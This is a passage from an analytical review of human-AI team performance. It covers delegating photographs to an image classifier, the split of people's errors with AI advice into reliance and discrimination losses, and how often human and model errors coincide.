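Both versions of the rule more than doubled delegation but had little effect on accuracy. Only the 2.7-point difference between the enforced rule and no advice was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.048). Neither group with the rule did detectably better than the AI alone. The enforced rule is the closest human counterpart to inversion, yet it left more than four times as many delegation errors as inversion did.

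The enforced-rule group handed about 20 more photographs to the AI than the group without advice, and got 2.7 more right. The AI's success rate on those extra photographs was therefore about 13 percentage points higher than the workers' would have been. The expected difference for randomly chosen photographs was about five points, so the workers seem to have chosen somewhat better than chance, though the estimate is rough. But workers without advice made about 15 delegation errors per batch, so 20 well-chosen changes could have produced far more than 2.7 extra correct answers.

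### Did people not know what they didn't know?

Fügener and colleagues conclude that the main problem was weak metaknowledge rather than aversion to AI. Workers who learned the rule followed it, which suggests that they were willing to delegate. Workers delegated more often when they felt less certain, whether or not they knew the rule. But on hard photographs, their certainty was only weakly related to whether they answered correctly.

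The evidence for this last point is fairly strong. Without advice, average certainty on the fitted line for easy photographs rises from about 2.8 when 70% of people get the photograph right to 3.7 when 95% do. For hard photographs, it rises only from about 2.8 when 20% get the photograph right to 2.9 when 60% do. The estimated slope is 3.5 for easy photographs and 0.25 for hard ones, and even the top of the 95% confidence interval for the hard ones, about 1.0, is well below the slope for the easy ones.

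Still, workers knew a good deal about their own abilities. In the group without advice, they correctly classified 43% of the photographs they kept when their certainty was 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. These figures combine easy and hard photographs, so workers may still have judged their abilities poorly on the hard ones. But the figures don't support the stronger claim in the 2019 version that people "did not know what they did not know".

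The AI's scores separated right answers from wrong ones much more sharply than people's certainty did. The AI was right on 98.6% of the photographs it kept and would have been right on only 15% to 29% of those it handed over. A person who kept only the photographs they were certain about would still have got 13% of them wrong, and would have handed over many that they could have classified correctly.

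The photographs that people were unsure about also seem to have been hard for the AI. If workers under the enforced rule correctly classified 87% of the photographs they kept, as workers without advice did at certainty 4, then the AI must have correctly classified only about 59% of those it received, compared with 77% overall. Handing over an uncertain photograph therefore gained less than the AI's overall accuracy would suggest, which helps explain why so much extra delegation gained so little.

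Weak metaknowledge about individual photographs also can't explain why workers who delegated scored lower than the AI alone. They knew the AI's overall accuracy and would have scored 77% by delegating every photograph, without judging any of them. They chose to keep most of the work, so they must have overestimated their own overall accuracy, doubted the AI or wanted to do the job themselves.

In the 2019 version, Fügener and colleagues report that people overestimated how many photographs they had labelled correctly by 8% on average. With that error, someone who scored 72% to 74% would believe they had scored 77% to 80%, as good as the AI or slightly better, and would see no reason to delegate everything. This is also a failure to judge one's own ability, but it differs from being unable to tell one hard photograph from another. A person could correct the overestimate just by learning their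 average score.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) reach a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found also resembles inversion. The AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the uncertain ones, though they are also shown the AI's prediction.

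Some workers may still have been reluctant to use the AI. Those under the enforced rule reported higher certainty than the others on both easy and hard photographs. For a photograph that 40% of people get right, their average certainty on the fitted line was 3.2, compared with 2.8 without advice. Fügener and colleagues suggest that workers may have overstated their certainty to stop the computer from delegating. Workers who did this followed the rule less willingly than the delegation rate implies, and this group's certainty ratings are a poor measure of what people knew.

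People may also avoid AI because they worry about how using it looks to others. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studies this concern among workers who label images and can switch to an AI's recommendation. The concern is less likely to explain Fügener and colleagues' results, because they paid workers for correct answers whether or not the AI had supplied them. It could matter more in a workplace where a manager can see who relies on the AI.

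### Feedback and low-resolution photographs

If people delegate badly because they misjudge their own ability, seeing their results might help. Fügener and colleagues tested this twice. In the study from the 2019 version, 604 workers labelled two sets of 50 photographs. After each photograph in the first set, half of the workers saw whether they had been right and what the correct answer was. Some workers from each half could then delegate in the second set.

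Feedback had almost no effect. Workers who could delegate handed over 19% of the second set and scored 76% without feedback, and handed over 20% and scored 77% with it. Being able to delegate raised accuracy by 5.4 points, a gain well beyond chance in this larger study. This qualifies the published abstract's statement that people did not benefit from delegating to the AI, though delegation only brought them roughly level with the AI.

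The 2021 version reports a different feedback study, with 289 workers. After each photograph, one group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. They scored 54.4%, compared with 53.4% for workers without feedback, and both groups delegated about 12% of the photographs. Feedback didn't help people judge the hard photographs either.

These scores are about 20 points lower than those in the earlier experiments. Fügener and colleagues attribute the drop to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the COVID-19 pandemic. In both groups, at least half the workers delegated no more than one photograph in 100, although a worker who scored 53% could have gained about 24 points by delegating everything. People who weren't paying attention to the task may not have paid attention to the feedback either. The 2019 study is therefore the better test, but its 50 photographs with feedback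 gave workers at most about an hour's experience.

A fourth study in the 2021 version tested whether the AI would still delegate well on photographs unlike those in its training. Reducing the resolution of all 100 photographs lowered the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. Workers with no AI scored 48.1%. Those who could delegate to the AI scored 51.2% and handed over only 7.6% of the photographs.

Fügener and colleagues then simulated inversion with many thresholds. Inversion did better than either party alone at every threshold below 0.95. Accuracy was highest, at about 63%, with a threshold of 0.50. Picking the best threshold after seeing the results can exaggerate a method's success, but the original rule would have used the workers' average accuracy, which is close to 0.50.

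A full split isn't possible for the low-resolution photographs because their ceiling isn't reported. But inversion scored 63%, so the ceiling must be at least that high. If the two groups of workers were equally able, at least 12 of the 49 points of error in the teams where people delegated were delegation errors.

### What a stronger AI would change

Inception v3 is now ten years old, and Fügener and colleagues collected all their data between 2018 and 2021. More recent work on people and image classifiers often relies on similar models. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta reused the 2019 data, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses noisy ImageNet photographs with five older classifiers, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet. These papers can test new ways to divide the work, but they can't show whether the split is the same with a current model.

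With a stronger AI, people who misjudge their own abilities would lose more, while an AI that delegates well would have less to gain. Suppose an AI labels 95 of the 100 photographs correctly, while people still score 71.7% and still correctly label 56% of the photographs the AI gets wrong, as in the first experiment. The human-only share falls from 12.9% to 2.8% and the both-wrong share from 10.1% to 2.2%, so even perfect delegation could raise the AI's score by only 2.8 points. But the AI-only share rises from 18.2% to 26.1%, so a person who keeps all the work makes more delegation errors.

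The table would also change with a different human team, since the 10.1% both-wrong share applies to one worker paired with this AI. In their appendix, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta estimate that when the AI's score is 0.3, one person is right about 53% of the time, while the pooled answer of ten people is right about 80% of the time. In their simulation with one worker's time available per photograph, the best division assigns the 64 easiest photographs to the AI, the 20 hardest to small groups of people, and each of the other 16 to one person who sees the AI's advice. A larger team could therefore correctly label many items that a single worker and the AI both get wrong.

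Evidence from current language models is less encouraging for inversion. Xu and colleagues tested a combination of human and AI answers on the questions described earlier, 8.9% of which only the human panel answered correctly. The combination scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. It gained 0.4 of a possible 8.9 points, whereas Inception v3 gained 10.0 of a possible 12.9 by delegating. Of the combination's 30.7 points of error, 8.5 are delegation errors and the rest come from questions that both the panel and the AI got wrong. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the small human-only share and to confidence scores that failed to identify the questions people should answer.

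Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations of models, tasks and methods. Even when they picked the best method for each configuration after seeing the test results, the team averaged 0.3 points below the stronger party alone. They also found that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time for Anthropic's Sonnet and 68% for Google's Gemini, where chance would be 50%. For Inception v3, the counts of kept and handed-over photographs imply a figure of at least 84%. The tasks are very different, so this doesn't show that newer models have worse metaknowledge in general. But an AI needs a reliable signal of its own mistakes to delegate well, and higher accuracy doesn't guarantee one.

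## Relying on the AI too often and relying on it for the wrong items

The workers who delegated photographs never saw the AI's answers. In many other experiments, people receive the AI's answer as advice and choose between it and their own.

Guo and colleagues divide the loss from wrong choices in this setting into *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong items. "Discrimination" here means telling good advice from bad.

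### Measuring the two losses

Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between two answers, the one the person would give alone and the one the AI gives. When the two agree, the choice makes no difference. A person's reliance rate is therefore the share of disagreements on which they go with the AI. The framework compares four scores:

- The *baseline* is the score from always following the same party, whichever is better overall.
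- The *best attainable score* is the score of someone who makes the best possible use of the item and both answers when choosing between them.
- The *best score at the person's reliance rate* is the score of someone who chooses just as well but has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- The *observed score* is what the person actually achieved.

The possible gain is the best attainable score minus the baseline, and both losses are fractions of it:

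*reliance loss = (best attainable score − best score at the person's rate) / possible gain*

*discrimination loss = (best score at the person's rate − observed score) / possible gain*

Researchers have to estimate the best attainable score, which raises the difficulties described earlier. To estimate it for a given rate of reliance, Guo and colleagues rank each participant's items by how much more likely the AI is to be right than the participant. They then use the AI's answers, starting from the top of the list, until they reach the participant's own rate of reliance.

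Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten items, each with only two possible answers, so either the person or the AI is right each time. The AI is right on six and the person on four. The person follows the AI on eight items and is right to do so on five. They keep their own answer on the other two and are right to do so on one, which gives them a score of 6.

The baseline is the score from always following the AI, which is also 6. Perfect choices would score 10, so the possible gain is 4. Someone who must follow the AI eight times can score at most 8, by following it on the six items it gets right and two it gets wrong, and keeping their own right answer on the other two. The reliance loss is therefore (10 − 8) / 4 = 0.5, and the discrimination loss is (8 − 6) / 4 = 0.5. The losses add up to 1 because the person gained nothing over the baseline.

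The person wrongly followed the AI three times and wrongly kept their own answer once. Two of these four errors are discrimination loss, because the person could have corrected them by swapping one of the wrongly followed items with the wrongly kept one, without changing how often they followed the AI. The other two are reliance loss, because correcting them would have required following the AI less often. By contrast, under the common definition, which Raees and Papangelis also use, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance, so three of the four errors would be over-reliance.

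The same pairing works whenever exactly one party is right on each disagreement and perfect choices are possible. A person can then make two kinds of error: wrongly following the AI and wrongly keeping their own answer. Before dividing by the possible gain, the discrimination loss is twice the smaller of the two error counts, and the reliance loss is the difference between them. Someone who makes five errors of each kind therefore has no reliance loss, even though the common definition counts the five times they wrongly followed the AI as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" only for a reliance rate higher than the best one.

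They measure the loss in points because a wrong rate costs nothing if both parties are only guessing.

### Why changing the rate may not recover the reliance loss

A person who starts following the AI more or less often recovers the full reliance loss only if they change their decisions on the right items. Suppose the person in the example hears that they follow the AI too much and takes back two of the eight items at random. The AI was right on five of those eight, so they lose half a point on average. To recover the reliance loss of two points, they would have to take back exactly the right two items. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change aimed at one of the losses will probably affect the other too.

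Like the split between delegation and execution errors, this split depends on what the person could have known. The example has so far assumed that the person could recognise the right answer every time. Suppose instead that they can tell only whether an item is a date or a name. The AI is right on four of the five disagreements about dates and two of the five about names. The best policy is to follow the AI only on dates, which scores 7. Someone who had to follow it eight times would do best to follow it on all five dates and any three names, which scores 6.4 on average.

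The baseline and the observed score are both still 6, so the possible gain is now only 1. The reliance loss is 0.6 and the discrimination loss is 0.4, so following the AI too often is now the larger problem, even though the person made the same ten choices.

### Three earlier experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments from 2019 and 2021, which used much older AI systems than today's. The paper charts the losses without listing the values, so only the direction and rough size of each result are clear.

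In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether reviews of 20 Chicago hotels were genuine or fake. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers had made up the other half. The AI was a simple classifier based only on which words a review contained. It was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time.

Lai and Tan varied how much help people received, from explanations without a verdict to the AI's verdict and a statement of the AI's accuracy. People did better and accepted more of the AI's verdicts as the help increased. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the five conditions in which people saw a verdict. In almost all of them, people scored below the baseline of always following the AI. The best attainable score was only slightly above that baseline, because people's own answers added little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment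 was poorly suited to studying whether a team can do better than either member alone.

A small possible gain also makes the losses look very large. If always following the AI scores 87% and the best attainable score is 89%, the possible gain is only 2 points. People who score 73% then have a combined loss of (89 − 73) / 2 = 8, compared with 1 in the ten-item example. These fractions are useful for comparing conditions within an experiment, but they can mislead when the possible gain differs between experiments.

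In the hotel experiment, people who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap marking important words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI would do better than them. It isn't clear how it did this, since every review came with the same figure. Perhaps people who knew the AI was usually right overruled it only when they were especially sure.

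The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They chose an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could help the other. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw explanations for its top one or two choices. The teams did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not detectably improve their scores. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations raised people's scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong.

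Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. The teams beat the baseline but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions.

The design may help explain why the excess reliance reduced accuracy so little. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, following the AI a little more often gains about as many correct answers as it loses. With several answer options, the two can also disagree and both be wrong, and then the choice of whom to follow doesn't affect accuracy.

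The discrimination loss doesn't show why people relied on the AI for the wrong questions. They might have misjudged the AI's chance of being right or their own. Guo and colleagues leave that distinction to future work. In the photograph experiments, people's poor judgement of their own answers was a large part of the problem.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues in 2021, laypeople read short profiles of offenders and predicted whether each would be re-arrested, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

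Guo and colleagues found that the baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the AI's prediction at once, so the same accuracy fell further short of what was possible. People who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped them follow the AI at a better rate, but not choose the right cases in which to follow it. This is the least secure of the three results. In their appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with another method, and there the improvement in reliance loss belongs to the group that saw the AI's prediction at once. That group also gave no earlier answer of their own, so it is harder to tell when they followed the AI against their own judgement.

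On the probability question, people can also settle on a number between their own and the AI's. Suppose the person predicts a 20% chance of re-arrest and the AI predicts 80%, and the score is one minus the squared error. If the true chance is 50%, either prediction scores 0.66 on average, while answering 50% scores 0.75. A framework that allows only a choice between the two answers can therefore understate what a team could achieve. Guo and colleagues list this among their framework's limitations.

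### Ten datasets with the opposite pattern

Discrimination loss isn't always the larger problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, fake videos, news headlines and other matters. The datasets include the hotel reviews and the re-arrest predictions. The paper used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to measure separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to take advice in general.

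People's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In these cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also followed the AI's advice too rarely.

The pairing method gives a rough estimate of how many errors each problem caused. Out of every hundred cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. At the reported rates, people wrongly kept their own answer about 14 times and wrongly followed the AI about three times. About 11 of the 17 errors are therefore reliance loss, and the other five or six are discrimination loss. This is the reverse of the LSAT result, and the under-reliance is large.

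Yet people would have gained only three or four points by following the AI in every disagreement. They would have gained the 14 right answers they had rejected, but lost about ten that they had got right by keeping their own answers. To recover all 11 points of reliance loss, they would also have needed to know which advice to take.

The balance varied between datasets. For the hotel reviews, Berger and colleagues found that taking more advice would have helped people a lot, because the AI was much more accurate than they were. In another of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people working alone scored 88% and the AI scored 84%. Their willingness to take advice was already close to neutral, so they could improve mainly by getting better at telling good advice from bad.

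### Gaining accuracy just by following more often

A team's accuracy can rise because people follow the AI more often, even if they haven't become better at judging its advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out how much of a rise could come from following the AI more often. Its framework applies to decisions with two possible answers and doesn't require people to answer alone first. It uses the AI's accuracy, the team's accuracy and the adherence rate, which is the share of all the AI's answers that people accept.

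In the paper's main example, an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven. If the person accepts the seven right ones and rejects the three wrong ones, the score is 100%. Each wrong recommendation accepted also means a right one rejected, so the score falls to 80% with one wrong acceptance, 60% with two, and 40% with three. The same 70% adherence rate can therefore produce scores from 40% to 100%.

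Now suppose the person can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all. They accept the same share of each, so their expected accuracy is:

*accuracy = adherence × AI accuracy + (1 − adherence) × (1 − AI accuracy)*

With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accepting half its recommendations gives an accuracy of 50%, and accepting 90% gives 66%. A person can gain these 16 points without learning anything about when the AI is wrong. Someone who can't tell when it is wrong would do best to accept everything, which gives 70%.

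Schoeffer and colleagues use the same reasoning to show when a person can't improve on the AI. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 items, a person can correct at most ten mistakes. A person who rejects more than 20 recommendations must therefore reject more right ones than wrong ones.

A person can also beat the AI by luck in a small experiment. In the ten-item example, someone who accepts seven recommendations at random has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. A few successful decisions are therefore weak evidence that the person is adding anything.

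Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a measure of reliance quality, which runs from zero for the lowest possible accuracy at a given adherence rate to one for the highest. They say it allows fair comparisons between studies with different AI systems, but this is doubtful. If an AI is right 70% of the time, someone who accepts half its recommendations at random has an expected score of 0.5, while someone who accepts 70% at random has an expected score of 0.3. The scores differ even though neither person is telling good advice from bad. A score should therefore be compared with the one expected from random acceptance at the same adherence rate and AI accuracy.

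That comparison matters for one of the reanalysed experiments, a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues of fixed and interactive explanations. People accepted 86% to 88% of the AI's recommendations, and their reliance quality was 0.29 with fixed explanations and 0.22 with interactive ones. Random acceptance would have given about 0.33. With either kind of explanation, people did no better than chance at picking which recommendations to reject, and they scored about six points below the AI alone.

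A recent experiment with a newer model follows the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, some saw explanations, and some saw both. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

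People who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right 61.8% of the time, and those who saw everything were right 66.9% of the time. The people who saw everything accepted more of the right verdicts (77.4% versus 67.8%) but also rejected fewer of the wrong ones (35.4% versus 43.8%), although the second difference could be due to chance.

By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, people who chose at random when to follow the AI would have gained about 4.6 points of accuracy from the extra adherence alone. The actual gain was 5.1 points, so nearly all of it could have come from following the AI more often.

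People who saw only the overall verdict wrongly rejected it in 24.2% of decisions and wrongly accepted it in 14.1%, a difference of about ten points. Among people who saw everything, the figures were 17.0% and 16.1%. This second group accepted 74% of the AI's verdicts, and 75% of the verdicts were correct, so they lost almost no accuracy by accepting too many or too few. They still got a third of their decisions wrong because they rejected some correct verdicts and accepted some incorrect ones, whereas they would have got a quarter wrong by accepting every verdict.

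### Handing over a question and adopting an answer

Most experiments study either delegation or advice, so they can't compare how the same people handle both. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using 24 matches of quizbowl, a competitive trivia game. In these matches, 23 experienced human players teamed up with 16 AI agents, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that are no longer current. The matches included 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions.

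Delegation took place in the opening question of each round. A moderator read out clues that became easier, and any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and its chance to answer. Between rounds, teams could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering opening questions for the rest of the game. They had to decide whether to mute it without knowing how it would answer. In one match, the moderator described a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the AI.

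This is looser delegation than passing one photograph to a classifier. A human could still beat an unmuted AI to the buzzer, and each muting decision covered many questions. The number of decisions is also uncertain. The preprint's summary of the data lists 387 responses to opening questions but only about 150 muting decisions.

The human players decided whether to adopt the AI's answers on the bonus questions. They first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final answer. The game recorded their first answer, so the researchers could see what the AI's advice changed.

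Teams handled both decisions fairly well. In the preprint, whose figures differ slightly from the published version's, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates active throughout. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late. These comparisons are estimates, because nobody knows whether a human would have answered a question correctly after an AI got it wrong.

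The preprint reports that on the bonus questions, the humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. Someone who ignored the humans and always knew which of the two AI teammates to believe would have scored 77.6%. Unlike most of the teams described so far, these teams clearly did better than their members. The question writers had tried to write questions on which humans and AI would have different strengths, which gave the teams more to gain.

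In the published version, teams missed a right AI answer in 3.7% of opportunities and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one in 1.5%. These rates are low partly because many of the choices were easy. According to the preprint, in about half the cases the humans had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, so they had little reason to reject the AI's. When they were confident but wrong, they failed to switch in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure.

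The definitions also leave out some errors. A team counts as under-relying only if it sticks with its own wrong answer. If it drops that answer but follows the wrong AI teammate when the other was right, neither rate includes the mistake. When the humans didn't know the answer and had to decide which AI to believe, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time.

The AI teammates' confidence scores did little to help resolve disagreements between humans and AI, since choosing by reported confidence did about as well as chance. Teams also missed 60.7% of opportunities when an AI agreed with their wrong first answer, although the matching figure in the preprint is based on only 31 cases. Whether such agreement deserves any weight depends on how much the human and the AI rely on the same evidence.

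Players seemed to learn over the rounds, as their success at picking the right AI answer when the two AI teammates disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. They saw the results of their choices as they played, but the rounds also had different themes, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. Feedback had little effect on the crowd workers who delegated photographs. The quiz players were experts, saw explanations as well as answers, and could discuss them with teammates.

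### Is a wrong adoption a delegation error?

If a quiz team replaces its own correct answer with an AI's wrong one, this looks like a delegation error by the outcome standard, because the team would have gotten the item right by keeping its answer.

The team's wrong choice isn't an execution error, because the loss was avoidable. Someone might object that the humans failed to execute their own task of checking the AI's answer, since people who lack the knowledge to answer a question often lack the knowledge to check an answer to it. But that only explains why the team chose wrongly, and doesn't make the loss unavoidable.

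Wrong adoptions are still worth counting separately from wrong handovers. One bonus question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The human players correctly answered nitrogen. One AI's reasoning was correct, but an arithmetic mistake led it to answer carbon with 93% confidence. The other AI answered nitrogen, and the team kept its own answer.

Suppose the team had handed the question to the first AI without seeing its answer. If that AI was usually better at chemistry, this would have been a sensible decision that turned out badly, and the information standard would not count it as a delegation error. Adopting "carbon" after reading the explanation would be harder to excuse, because the team knew much more and could have checked the arithmetic. The outcome standard gives the same result in both cases.

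An *adoption error* is therefore best treated as a delegation error that someone makes after seeing the answers. It should be counted with other delegation errors but listed separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes two forms, over-reliance (wrongly switching to the AI's answer) and incorrect self-reliance (wrongly keeping one's own).

A third kind of error, mentioned at the start, occurs when a right answer is lost through the exchange between the person and the AI. The table covers the main possibilities for one person and one AI.

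| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Entry in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The AI's | Adoption error (wrongly followed) |
| Wrong | Right | The person's | Adoption error (wrongly kept) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either party's | Execution error |
| At least one right | | A new, wrong answer | Loss through the exchange |
| Wrong | Wrong | A new, right answer | Gain through the exchange |

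A team can exceed its ceiling when the exchange produces a right answer that no member started with. In the quiz matches, the ceiling was 81.2%, the share of bonus questions on which at least one human or AI answer was right, and the teams' final accuracy was 81.7%. According to the preprint, teams found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where nobody had it at first, which would add about one point. But these figures don't fully reconcile, because at the preprint's error rates, wrong choices should have lowered accuracy by nearly three points, leaving the teams below the ceiling.

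Without the person's own first answer, researchers can't separate all the adoption errors from the execution errors. Mishra and colleagues' participants saw the AI's verdict from the start. When they rejected a correct verdict, they made an adoption error, because the AI had given them the right answer. Among the people who saw only the overall verdict, these mistakes account for 24.2 points of error, and accepting wrong verdicts accounts for the other 14.1. Some of the people who accepted a wrong verdict might have judged the price correctly without the AI, while others would have made the same mistake alone.

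## Items that are hard for both human and AI

The number of execution errors a team makes depends on how often the human and the AI each fail and on whether they fail on the same items. For example, a photograph of a dog half hidden behind a sofa may well be hard for both a person and an image classifier to label. *Shared difficulty* is the tendency of the same items to be hard for both the human and the AI.

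As before, pH(x) and pA(x) are the human's and the AI's chances of getting item x right. Let h and a be the averages of those chances over the whole batch. If the parties' luck on any one item is independent, both fail on item x with probability (1 − pH(x))(1 − pA(x)). Averaging over the batch gives:

*Pr(both wrong) = (1 − h)(1 − a) + Cov(pH, pA)*

The first term is the share of items that both parties would get wrong if the batch had no shared difficulty. The covariance, Cov(pH, pA), is the average of the product of the two chances minus the product of their averages. It is positive when items that are hard for one party tend to be hard for the other. The formula omits any dependence between the two answers within a single item, such as when a shadow misleads both parties at once.

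In Fügener and colleagues' first photograph experiment, people alone were right 71.7% of the time and the AI 77.0%. Without shared difficulty, both would fail on 0.283 × 0.230 = 6.5% of the photographs, so perfect delegation could reach 93.5% accuracy. Both actually fail on 10.1%, a covariance of 0.036, which lowers that ceiling by 3.6 points to 89.9%. By the same figures, people correctly label about 76% of the photographs that the AI gets right, but only 56% of those it gets wrong.

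### How often human and AI errors coincide

Vision researchers measure this overlap with *error consistency*, which uses Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance. Two parties agree on an item in this sense if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Kappa compares the observed agreement with c, the agreement expected from two parties with the same accuracies and no shared difficulty:

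*kappa = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c), where c = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)*

Kappa is zero when errors coincide no more often than chance predicts, and one when both parties fail on exactly the same items. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) shows that kappa also equals twice the covariance divided by 1 − c, where c is the agreement expected by chance, so it expresses shared difficulty on another scale. For Fügener and colleagues' photographs, observed agreement is 68.9% and c is 61.7%, so kappa is about 0.19.

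Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 black silhouettes of objects and compared their errors with those of ten people. The average kappa between two people was 0.49. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and 30 of those had a lower kappa with people than people had with each other. Models with similar accuracy could have very different kappas with people. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.5% of the time with a kappa of 0.59, and Opus 4.7 was right 81.2% of the time with a kappa of 0.33.

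Because of that difference, the formula implies that an average participant could raise Opus 4.6's score by at most 5.0 points and Opus 4.7's by at most 7.5, even though Opus 4.7 had fewer mistakes to correct. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 80 images.

A change that makes a model's errors more like people's can also make it a worse partner. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred distorted photographs before giving them to a classifier. Its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. This helps someone who wants a model of human vision, but a team would get an AI that makes more mistakes and shares more of them with people. On another set of distorted images, *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45.

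The table shows the photograph experiment alongside three comparisons of people with language models. The kappas and the shares expected if difficulty were not shared are calculated from the published accuracies and counts.

| Items | Human accuracy (%) | AI accuracy (%) | Both wrong, expected (%) | Both wrong, observed (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet photographs | 71.7 | 77.0 | 6.5 | 10.1 | 0.19 |
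| 952 mixed questions | 49.9 | 68.9 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 0.26 |
| 3,957 safety-related questions | 62.5 | 65.3 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 0.39 |
| 89 items judged by senior experts | 41.6 | 62.9 | 21.7 | 22.5 | 0.03 |

The 952 questions come from Xu and colleagues, the 3,957 from Shi and colleagues and the 89 from *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. On the 89, the experts and the model show almost no shared difficulty, although with so few items the true kappa could easily be 0.2. All three comparisons use the majority or most common answer of several people. Voting removes many individual mistakes but not the difficulties that most people share, which may be why two of the kappas are higher than the kappa for single workers and photographs.

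Shi and colleagues also compared people and a second AI as partners for a model. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Pairing either model with people gave a ceiling of 78% to 79%, compared with 74.9% for pairing the two models with each other.

The overlap also depends on how researchers collect the human answers. When Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, the groups' accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. This drop would raise the share of questions that both got wrong from 22.0% to about 27.6%. A four-outcome table therefore needs answers that people gave before seeing the AI's.

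Very strong models still tend to fail where people do. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 Dutch test puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. Each puzzle received three human answers, and for 43 puzzles all three were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% overall and 72.5% on those 43, which means about 93% on the rest. It was about four times as likely to fail on one of those 43 puzzles as on one of the others. It still solved most of the 43, so "hard for people" poorly describes what is hard for the model.

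Other comparisons also find only a loose connection. *RIDE* (2025) compares human difficulty ratings of 2,000 mathematics questions with the accuracy of 35 models and finds a correlation of −0.52, where −1 would be a perfect match. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), a study of Japanese quizzes, 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" to a question that GPT-4o often answered with "torch". *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade short written answers, finds no reliable link between how well human graders agree with each other on a question and how well a model agrees with them.

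Kappa can mislead when one party is much more accurate than the other. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time and a person 70%, and the person also fails on every item the AI gets wrong. The person can't correct any of the AI's mistakes, yet kappa is only 0.09, because the person makes many errors that the AI doesn't. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses this dependence on the two accuracies. Someone planning a team should look at how often the person is right on the AI's errors, as well as kappa.

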